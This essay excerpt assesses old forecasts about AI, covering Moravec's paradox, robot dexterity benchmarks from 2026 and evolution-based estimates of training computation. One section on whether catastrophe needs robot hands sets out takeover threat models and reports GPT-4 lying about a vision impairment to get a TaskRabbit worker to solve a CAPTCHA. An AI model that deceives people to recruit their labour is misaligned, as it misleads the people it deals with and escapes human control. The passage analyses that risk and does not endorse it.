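Moravec's paradox arises partly because we judge machines against humans, who are extremely good at walking and bad at arithmetic. This makes it easier for a calculator to outperform us than for a walking robot to do so.

Moravec also put a number on the hidden work. The retina contains about 0.02 grams of image-processing tissue, which checks about a million tiny regions for edges or motion, ten times a second. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each check:

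1,000,000 regions × 10 checks per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Robotics researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had computers that ran about a million instructions per second. That was a thousandth of what a robot needed for perception alone, before deciding where to go, though a similar computer could play respectable chess.

### Harder does not mean first

The evolutionary timeline supports the prediction that the longer ago a skill evolved, the harder it will be for engineers to reproduce. Brooks also concluded that machines must master the old skills before they can acquire the new ones. He cited with approval Moravec's argument that mobility, sharp vision and the ability to survive in a changing environment are a necessary basis for true intelligence. Moravec's 2008 forecast also followed the order of evolution. He expected robots with roughly the mind of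 a lizard by about 2010, then robots comparable to a mouse and later a monkey, and by 2040 a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities.

The skills that took evolution longest could be the hardest for machines without having to come first. Evolution had to produce movement and sensing before reasoning, because every animal along the way had to feed itself and stay alive, but an engineer can build a machine that only reasons and supply its power.

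Brooks knew that the timeline could also support the opposite view. Evolution moved very quickly once it had produced symbols, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could skip the long early stretch. He replied that robots built on symbols performed worse than robots built his way. His six-legged, one-kilogram robot Genghis walked over rough ground with no central model of its body. This was good evidence about how to build a robot in 1990, but it had little bearing on machines that don't need to walk.

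### Brooks's four abilities

In his 2008 essay, which appeared alongside pieces by Zorpette and Horgan in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report, Brooks named four abilities that any artificial general intelligence would need:

- the object recognition of a 2-year-old
- the language of a 4-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old
- the social understanding of an 8-year-old

He thought building a machine with all four abilities might take 10 years or 100 and would require fundamental breakthroughs. The list is a fair test because Brooks chose it himself, before deep learning, and because the four abilities differ greatly in evolutionary age. If older abilities are harder for machines, machines should have acquired language first and object recognition last.

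Machines caught up with people first in object recognition. By 2015, the best networks in the photograph contest that the Toronto group had won in 2012 missed fewer than 5 percent of the pictures, slightly better than a person who had practiced. Current models still do worse when images are poor. In October 2026, testers connected four leading general models to simulated robots in a contest called RoboColiseum. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that every model's score dropped when the testers degraded the camera images, for instance by adding noise or blocking part of the lens. Small children cope with smeared windows and dim bedrooms, so the models do not yet fully match a 2-year-old.

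In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. This language ability is well beyond what Brooks asked for, since no 4-year-old could impersonate an adult for five minutes.

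Social understanding is harder to judge. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests. A typical question describes a situation and asks what someone feels or what would be best to do, with several answers to choose from. The models averaged 81 percent correct, and people averaged 56 percent in the studies that had validated the tests. But an 8-year-old can do more than choose from a list of answers, such as read faces, remember who fell out with whom last week and adjust when a joke goes badly.

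Dexterity is the ability that machines still lack.

| Ability | Rough age in evolution | Machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (age 2) | Hundreds of millions of years | Matched in clear images, less reliable in poor ones |
| Language (age 4) | Probably under a million years | Exceeded |
| Manual dexterity (age 6) | Tens of millions of years for grasping hands, a few million for making tools | Not matched |
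| Social understanding (age 8) | Tens of millions of years | Matched on written tests, unproven in daily life |

### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) sets out ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. The firm then scored it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

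The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. The models did much worse at chores that children do. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any item in the washing machine.

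A score of 61 out of 100 in a simulator does not reflect how real objects slip, bend and break. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The Chinese outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Most 6-year-olds can unfold a T-shirt, though many are still learning to tie knots.

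The most impressive figure is a 96 percent success rate in tests on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, reported in Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Humanoid robots made by Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins, in the order the line needed them, and placed them in the right containers. According to Gasgoo, one model kept track of the workflow while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and five-fingered hands. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, on November 10. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable model of its kind.

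That is a real job on a production line, but it is also a proof of concept with one kind of part. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google had not disclosed how long the task took, how many trials the robots made or how fast the line was moving. The 96 percent figure also depends on what counts as one attempt. If it is the rate for a single bracket, and failures are independent, a robot would complete a kit of 20 brackets without an error only 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). A robot that fails once in 25 attempts needs a person nearby. Moravec recalled in his 2008 article that factory customers wanted about six months of work without trouble, and would send back a robot that ran flawlessly for a month and then wedged itself in a corner or rolled over someone's foot.

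DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over earlier models, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. These are relative gains, so a doubled success rate can mean a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90 percent.

Still, progress has sped up sharply. The testing company Playground combines many benchmarks into an index that compares robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older one called π0. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the leader's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before that. A system can beat π0 more often without completing the task, so a more useful measure is the share of tasks that the best system completes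 at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, this share rose from 25 to 43 percent in the same three months. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Fingers were harder than legs

The broad prediction about difficulty has held up well. Machines reached expert level in mathematics while still failing to put a plate in a rack, the contrast that Brooks and Moravec described. Gordon Moore made a similar point to *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, saying that human evolution had involved much more than intellect. He mentioned people's ability to manipulate their fingers, and did not see how machines would close that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than people. Moore admitted that he did not know why he felt this way, but his instinct about fingers was more accurate than many forecasts.

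The prediction does much worse on individual skills. Sight is one of the oldest abilities on Brooks's list, yet machines acquired it before language. Animals were walking hundreds of millions of years before any of them had fingers that could hold a cup, so if evolutionary age determined difficulty, walking should be harder for machines than handling objects. But walking to a goal is now the easy part of controlling a humanoid. DeepMind's previous robot model, released in July 2026, could already control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

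A defender of the premise could reply that skilled use of the hands depends on touch, which is ancient. It does, but almost every skill combines old parts with new ones. Reading uses the eyes, and conversation uses hearing. If a defender can wait to see which skills are hard for machines, then date those by their oldest part and the easy ones by their newest, the timeline will fit any result and cannot predict which skills will be hard.

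The supply of examples explains the record better. People have written down a great deal of reasoning and posted billions of captioned photographs, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingertips while loading a dishwasher. In one RoboColiseum trial, a model recognized a cooking pot but made the robot grip it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by the handles, the robot lifted it smoothly with both hands. The robot's body was good enough for the job, but the model had lacked knowledge so obvious to people that they rarely mention it. Moravec's explanation, a shortage of computing power, was surely part of the truth in the 1980s, but robots in 2026 still dropped dishes even though they had vastly more than a billion instructions a second available.

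Evolutionary age and a lack of examples could each explain why machines acquired manual dexterity last, but they have different implications for the future. A skill that is hard because evolution spent an immense time refining it should stay hard, while a skill that is hard for lack of examples should become easier once developers collect recordings, generate them in simulation or find ways for models to apply what they already know. Recent results favor the second explanation. On tasks that require precision, Playground measured no progress between August 2025 and August 2026, and then the leading model's odds rose 21-fold in three months. That pace may not continue, since three months is a short period and much of the rise came from two new models. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that dexterity must remain out of reach for a very long time.

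The claim about the order of difficulty therefore held in a weaker form. As of December 2026, skilled handling of objects is still harder for machines than abstract reasoning. But the gap is closing, and the age of a skill is a poor guide to its difficulty.

### The old skills arrived last

The premise that machines must master the old skills before they can get far with the new ones failed, because language models got very far with the new skills without being able to move anything. These models draw on the old skills of the people who wrote their training text, but that does not count as mastering those skills.

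In some recent cases, machines have even used writing and expert knowledge, the youngest skills in Brooks's timeline, to acquire the oldest. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its demonstrations included three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission, which led people to wonder whether it could control robots. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected the model to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams found the results astonishingly good after five rounds. By late November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. The models that Artificial Analysis tested improved by writing themselves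 notes and programs between attempts.

In the October contest, a specialized system called Paimon beat all four general models at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, while the general models did better than dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But a specialist with good physical skills and little general knowledge would support the sequence only if it were a necessary step toward reasoning, and nobody needed one for that.

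Brooks could still say that "true intelligence" includes looking after oneself in the physical world. The premise would then hold, because a machine that could not survive on its own would not count as truly intelligent, whatever else it could do. But the premise would no longer be reassuring, because a machine could be dangerous without being truly intelligent in this sense.

### Does a catastrophe need robot hands?

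If robots stay clumsy for another decade, there is a good case that machines can't do harm on the scale of civilization in that time, or at least not permanently. AI needs electricity and chips, and people run the power stations, mine the ore and replace failed hardware. A machine that wiped out humanity in 2026 would soon lose its power supply. Any system with long-term goals would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive and cooperative, and people could still refuse to work for it. Two of the older accounts of catastrophe also depend directly on physical skill. Moravec's robot industries could not outbid people for land and energy without robots that do the work, and Joy's self-copying robots must be able to build robots.

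The opposing argument is that a machine could get some of the world's eight billion people to do physical work for it. With access to money and email, it can hire, persuade or deceive them. In 2023, OpenAI reported a small example from safety tests done before GPT-4's release. The model told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment and got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Researchers had helped with parts of the exercise, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 could run a scheme on its own, but the worker did supply an ability the model lacked. Heads of government likewise order wars without doing any of the fighting. In Kaczynski's scenario, deception is unnecessary because people willingly do what the machines recommend.

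A machine also doesn't have to survive a catastrophe to cause one. It could help a small group make a weapon, or pursue a badly chosen goal until it destroyed the things it depended on. The need for human maintenance deters only a system that plans ahead and acts to keep itself running.

The argument from hands is convincing against catastrophes in which machines replace people and carry on without them, but weak against those in which machines act through people or other computers. It will stop applying once robots can do the maintenance. Machines that are good at engineering and programming can help make that happen sooner, as they already do when they write their own code for controlling a robot. Playground projects that, at the pace of progress since September, the best system would within a year complete 90 percent of the hardest tasks in a leading test on real robots, taking minutes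 and costing about $12 per task. Nordmann's warning about extending short trends applies to this projection as much as to any from 2008. Keeping a power station and a chip factory running without people also requires months of reliable work in places that no benchmark covers, so machines will probably still depend on human hands after they do well on the benchmarks.

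## Does evolution's slowness set the pace for engineers?

Brooks used the history of life to judge which abilities are hard to build. Other skeptics argued more simply that because natural selection needed billions of years to produce intelligence, engineers should not expect to do it in a few decades. Baum argued that evolution had performed an enormous amount of computation, which AI researchers would somehow have to match. Lanier suspected that any search through complicated designs must be slow. His version is the more reassuring, because a machine redesigning itself would also be conducting such a search. If he was right, nothing like Good's intelligence explosion could happen quickly.

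### Baum's estimate and Lanier's owls

Baum thought of evolution as a search for a short program. A short program that accounts for a lot of data has usually captured real structure in the world, so it tends to work on new cases too. The surest way to find the shortest one is to try every possible program in order of length, but there are 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits, which is soon too many to try. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's very rough estimate that 10³⁵ creatures lived in the process that led to people. That many trials would cover every program of up to about 115 bits, whereas Baum put the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits.

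Evolution must therefore work much better than trying everything. Baum imagined a method that finds the best *n*-bit program in *n*⁴ trials:

(80,000,000)⁴ ≈ 4 × 10³¹

Such a method might succeed with 10³⁵ creatures. Baum thought evolution had become this efficient partly because the search itself had evolved. For example, a gene called *ey* acts roughly as an instruction to build an eye, so a mutation can move or copy a whole working part instead of scrambling it. Sex speeds up evolution further by combining useful mutations from two parents. Baum thought backpropagation could never discover anything comparable, because it adjusts a network's weights but cannot alter the learning procedure.

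On this view, children learn quickly because their genes contain most of what they need. A child learning to talk mainly attaches labels to concepts that evolution built in. Laakso's review, *What Is Thought?* (2004), objected that linguists were far from agreeing on this. If Baum was right, though, an AI researcher who starts without the genome has to repeat the search that produced it.

The physicist Steve Hsu based a forecast on this in the week the *IEEE Spectrum* issue came out. Hsu (2008), in *The Singularity, AI and IEEE*, complained that most estimates covered the computation needed to run a brain and ignored the computation needed to evolve one. He was confident that the Singularity would not happen in his lifetime, and thought the best hope was to "cheat" by copying the brain as closely as possible. Baum was less pessimistic. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, reported that Baum had just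 moved to Berkeley to start a company whose first project was a world-class program for the board game Go.

Lanier pointed out that the parts of living things can change fast even though evolution as a whole is slow. Germs quickly become resistant to new antibiotics, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He suggested that it takes ages to explore the possible variations of something as complex as an organism and find the few that work. He thought that both organisms and software are built in layers, and that in every known example "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network on the Linux operating system and letting it grow with Moore's law until it had an insight and rewrote Linux. Lanier expected the network to be more like the germs, able to change quickly but not very much. He admitted that the parallel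 between evolution and software offered only "metaphorical support".

### Creatures that stopped improving

Lanier also had some direct evidence. Researchers had spent over a decade trying to evolve software, and he thought they had produced impressive curiosities but nothing that improved software in general. Brooks's *Flesh and Machines* (2002) describes the two most famous attempts.

Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for processing time. He started it with a single program that did nothing but copy itself. Some copies contained random errors, and since the rules slightly favored short programs, the descendants shrank. Soon there were parasites less than half the length of the original, which could not copy themselves but relied on longer programs to copy them. Parasites of the parasites followed, as did programs that could reproduce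 only in each other's company. Ray presented these results at a conference in 1991 to great excitement. Years of further work, some of it on thousands of computers connected over the internet, produced nothing much more interesting.

A few years later Karl Sims evolved whole bodies, made of simulated blocks with joints, sensors and small neural networks. He tested about a hundred creatures per generation in a world with realistic physics, scored them on how well they swam or crawled, and let the best reproduce. Some became snakelike swimmers and others grew flippers. When Sims rewarded movement over only a few seconds, he got very tall creatures that fell over. Other creatures moved by beating their own bodies with their limbs, exploiting a mistake in his physics program. Later he had creatures compete for a green block. Some grabbed it with a long arm, and others first shielded it from their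 opponent. Brooks reported that nobody had significantly improved on this work in more than five years.

Brooks considered four explanations for the stall: researchers had some settings wrong, the simulated worlds were too simple, computers were too slow, or some mathematics about living things was missing. He bet on the missing mathematics, which he called "the juice", and doubted that more computing power would be enough. As an example of a wrong setting, he suggested that neural networks might work better with five layers than with the usual three, though he could not see why they should. The network that won the photograph contest in 2012 had eight. Neural networks, then, improved mostly through more layers, data and computing power, without anyone first finding the missing mathematics.

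Artificial evolution itself never had a comparable breakthrough. Preposterous Universe's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation* describes more recent work in which self-replicating programs arose from random code, without a hand-written ancestor like Ray's. That is a better start than Tierra's, but it doesn't show that such programs can become much more complex. Lanier was right that nobody should count on evolution to write code, but his evidence came from blind search, and engineers had other ways to search.

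### Evolution's computation and the largest training run

Counting creatures is a crude measure of what evolution did, since a bacterium and a chimpanzee each count once. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead counted the work done by nervous systems in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on a computer. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with an effect on the world economy comparable to the industrial revolution's. She used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, the largest of which was the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons.

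Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a small worm, as her standard. She assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment and that each one's nervous system did the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP per second:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

As of July 2026, the research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. xAI released the language model in 2025, and its training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

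10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

By Cotra's figures, evolution used about 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4's training. The world's animals do as much computing as that entire training run every 50 seconds.

Both numbers are shaky. Cotra's depends on a guess about how much computation would match a worm's nervous system, and on the assumption that worms have always been about as common as they are now. It also covers only neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, which could take far more computation than simulating their brains. One reply was that very simple games, played for an enormously long time, might replace those surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made an earlier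 estimate from the number of neurons in insects. They concluded that repeating the history of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Cotra's figure is near the low end of that range.

The figure for Grok 4 is also an estimate, and Epoch AI can include only announced models whose computation it can work out. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the record from the same database up to August 2026 and warns that the numbers for recent and undisclosed models may change. The unreleased models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 may well have used more computation than Grok 4. The count also leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the computing models do to answer questions. But if all this added up to a thousand times Grok 4's training, evolution's total would still be 200 billion times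 larger. At the prices Cotra used for 2020, 10⁴¹ FLOP would have cost around 8 × 10²³ dollars, about ten billion years of the world's economic output.

The comparison is inexact because current models still can't do everything a person can. But they can do much of what Baum meant by thought, and developing them took nowhere near as much computation as evolution used.

### Why engineers needed so much less

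Engineers can move faster than evolution partly because of the way networks learn. An animal either leaves offspring or doesn't, and that one result reflects thousands of genes and a good deal of luck, so selection needs many generations to separate a slightly helpful mutation from the rest. After every batch of examples, backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight. Getting the same information about GPT-3 by testing a change to one weight at a time would take 175 billion runs of the network per batch, one for each weight, while backpropagation takes about as much computing as two runs. Baum was right that backpropagation cannot invent a better way to learn. Engineers did that by changing the design of the networks and the training data.

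Shulman and Bostrom also point out that evolution did much besides select for intelligence: it developed the chemistry of cells, kept immune systems and parasites adapting to each other, and repeatedly produced the same lethal mutations. In many environments, selection works against bigger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Engineers, by contrast, can score a program on reasoning alone. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save and thought 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten all possible. The gap between 10⁴¹ and the computation used to train Grok 4 is about 14 factors of ten.

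Finally, engineers had human writing to train networks on. Hsu had been right that researchers should take shortcuts, but he expected them to do it by copying the brain. He came closer in 2009, when he suggested that the future might be machine learning guided by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. AI companies later hired many people to rate and correct their models' answers.

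Baum's theory of what thought is has held up much better than his estimate of how much computation it requires. He held that a system which compresses enough data into a small enough form has captured real meaning. Laakso replied that file-compression programs such as WinZip understand nothing, and saw no reason why a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things better would be any different. A language model is almost exactly such a program, and it can prove theorems, whether or not it understands anything. Training a model to predict text is the same task as training it to compress text, because a compression program can use the model to store each word in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word.

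### Is borrowed knowledge limited by its source?

A defender of Baum can make the same reply as the defenders of embodiment, that language models relied on work already done by evolution and by everyone who ever wrote anything down. This is a fair account of where the models' knowledge came from, and it explains why a network with random weights could learn so much so quickly. But Baum's premise was reassuring because it implied that AI researchers would have to repeat that work, and they didn't have to, since text can be copied at almost no cost.

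Models trained on human writing need not stop at roughly human level when a computer can check their answers. This counters the more serious form of the reply, which is that a borrower can't go beyond the source. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without seeing a human game. After three days it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Similarly, in mathematics a model tries many proofs, a checker rejects the bad ones, and developers train the model further on those that succeed. The models that settled famous open problems in 2026 could not have copied the solutions, because nobody had written any.

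The limit may last longer where only human judgment can tell a good answer from a bad one. Even there, the limit would be high. No person has read more than a tiny part of what people have written, so a machine that only matched the best specialist in every field would know more than anyone alive.

Human culture also counts against Lanier's idea that searching through complicated designs must be slow. Cotra estimates that a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and age 32. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so all human thought comes to about 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of her total for evolution. People used it to invent farming, calculus and the computer, so human reasoning, however it works, searches much faster than mutation. Lanier himself remarked that evolution had produced marvelous feet, claws and fins but never a wheel, and he wondered whether human reasoning does something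 that Darwin's theory can't explain.

### Does our existence show that intelligence is easy?

Some alarmists used evolution to argue the opposite. Moravec argued from the 1970s on that if a blind process could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do it before long. He compared this to flight, which birds and bats had shown was possible before anyone built an airplane. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a similar argument in 2010.

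Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take extraordinary luck and evolve on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. The fact that it evolved here therefore can't by itself distinguish the two hypotheses, a problem called an observation selection effect. Our existence does prove that intelligence is physically possible, which Brooks and most other skeptics accepted, but it is little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce.

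Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. All observers see that evolution succeeded, so the observation favors neither hypothesis. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. This rescues Moravec's argument, because if intelligence evolves easily, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets would have observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same rule would also make people certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they gave the idea any chance.

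Without the self-indication assumption, the evidence has to come from facts that the selection effect does not guarantee. One such fact is that clever animals evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow therefore can't be extremely improbable. But all these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and none of them reached human-level intelligence.

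The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. If intelligence required *n* hard steps in sequence and all of them happened in time, the chance that they were finished within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f*ⁿ. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so *f* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps the chance is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, which is unremarkable. With a hundred it is about one in five billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the model suggests at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans arrived suspiciously late. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet, so it may typically take much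 longer than planets last.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that evolution still gave moderate support to the view that human-level AI was feasible, though this fell far short of the proof Moravec had in mind. Their point also casts doubt on 10⁴¹ FLOP as an estimate of the computation needed to evolve intelligence. If Earth was lucky, someone who reran evolution might have to simulate a great many planets before intelligence evolved on one of them.

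Deep learning has since given much better evidence that engineers can build capable machines. It doesn't settle how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because the machines learned from text written by humans, who were already intelligent.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological timelines

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that it is a mistake to use biology to predict when AI will arrive. He thought Moravec had made this mistake when he used a calculation about the retina to predict human-level AI around 2010. He thought others had made it when they added up the computation in evolution and concluded that AI was nowhere near, and that Cotra was making it again. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently,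 and that the amount an AI needs depends on how much its builders know, which changes every year and can't be worked out from biology.

He added that estimates based on evolution are predictably too high. Someone would repeat evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind. Engineers know more than that and keep learning, so they should need less effort than the estimates imply.

He was clearly right about the direction. Cotra would not have disputed this, since she doubted the evolution anchor and gave more weight to others. But her anchors also show how little biology narrows the estimate. They range from 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in one human life up to age 32, to 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution, and the choice between them affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Cotra was also skeptical of the lifetime anchor. She guessed that if it was the right one, training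 might take about a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime, or 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4's training computation came within a factor of two of that. Grok 4 has not transformed the world economy, so this doesn't show that the lifetime anchor was right, but the smallest biological figure has been a much better guide to the machines of 2026 than the largest.

Yudkowsky's claim that such methods never work may be too strong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with expecting AI to improve fairly smoothly as computation grew, where Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to invalidate the calculation. Her forecast centered on the 2050s, which now looks much too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast researchers would find ways to get more out of the same computation. She assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, and the real figure was about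 200 percent. With corrected growth rates, a later version of her model gives 2030. The correction concerns the growth of engineers' knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said could not be derived from biology.

### Verdicts and what the estimates still bound

Baum's premise that AI would have to take about as much computation as evolution did was wrong by a factor of trillions. He was right that intelligence takes a great deal of computation, more than most AI researchers of his day expected, but companies could afford the amount needed, so this did little to delay them. His argument was reassuring only if the required computation was out of reach, since it did not imply that a machine would be harmless once built.

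Lanier's claim that search through complex designs is inherently slow also failed. Training searches a space with billions of dimensions, and within months it turns a network with random weights into one that writes fluent prose.

His claim about layers held in a weaker form. A user can change what a language model does in seconds with a new instruction, and a developer can adjust it in days with further training, but these changes mostly draw on abilities from the original training run, which takes months. There are exceptions, such as a sharp rise in the length of tasks that models can complete, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. Still, if a machine needs a new training run to become much more capable, that takes months in a large data center, and people have some chance of noticing. This is modestly reassuring about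 an overnight explosion in capability, but months are still very short compared with the time evolution takes.

Evolutionary estimates can still serve as a rough ceiling on the computation needed to build powerful AI. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* recommends using biological anchors to bound the date of powerful AI rather than pinpoint it, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* treats the evolution anchor as the upper end of the range. The ceiling could be higher if engineers also had to simulate the environment, or if evolution failed to produce intelligence on many other planets, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that it may be far too low. Epoch AI finds that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP around 2045, though the cost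 would almost certainly stop them well before then. The ceiling rules out a confident claim that computing power must hold AI back however large the supply becomes. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why engineers, with gradient descent and a library of human knowledge, would do worse than blind mutation. The estimates set no minimum, so they give no reason to expect that dangerous AI is far away.

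## Must designers understand intelligence before they can build it?

Many skeptics argued that even with a powerful computer, nobody could write a program for intelligence without first knowing how intelligence works. Lanier pointed out that before machines could design their own successors, somebody would have to write the software that starts the process, and "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He thought his colleagues were hoping for software that would evolve by itself, which he considered a lazy retreat from trying to understand the problem.

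If Lanier was right, dangerous AI requires a scientific discovery first. Nobody can schedule that discovery the way chip makers plan next year's chip, and it might take centuries.

### What science was supposed to find first

In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, an update of his 2008 article, Horgan described the missing knowledge as the neural code, the rules that turn neurons' electrical pulses into perceptions, memories and intentions. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian showed that a sensory neuron fires faster as a stimulus gets stronger, which suggested that the brain counts pulses. If only the count matters, the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing, because each contains three pulses, but they can differ in meaning if timing matters too. Other researchers look for codes in the joint firing of many neurons. The enthusiasts calculated that a brain performs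 about 10 quadrillion operations a second. Some supercomputers had already passed that rate, but neuroscientists still had no idea what the code was.

Horgan mainly attacked the idea of uploading minds, which surely requires knowing the neural code. But not knowing the code holds back AI only if engineers have to copy the brain. The doubts Hofstadter gave the panel in Zorpette and Horgan were broader, because they concerned the complexity of life and intelligence in general.

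In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) gave the most general version of the argument. As a theoretical computer scientist, he was used to problems that he could state exactly but had no idea how to solve, and he had learned to ask which easier question needed an answer first. He thought AI researchers had many such questions to answer before they could build a human-level machine. If forced to guess, he expected the work to take many centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

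The best-known statement of the premise is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Paul Allen, a Microsoft co-founder who also founded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" for a singularity. They thought a "complexity brake" would slow this understanding, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

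AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument down by three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended duplication, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. But Allen and Greaves had a good answer: a scan becomes a working model only if someone knows how the scanned parts behave. Biologists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but 25 years later nobody could reproduce the worm's behavior from it.

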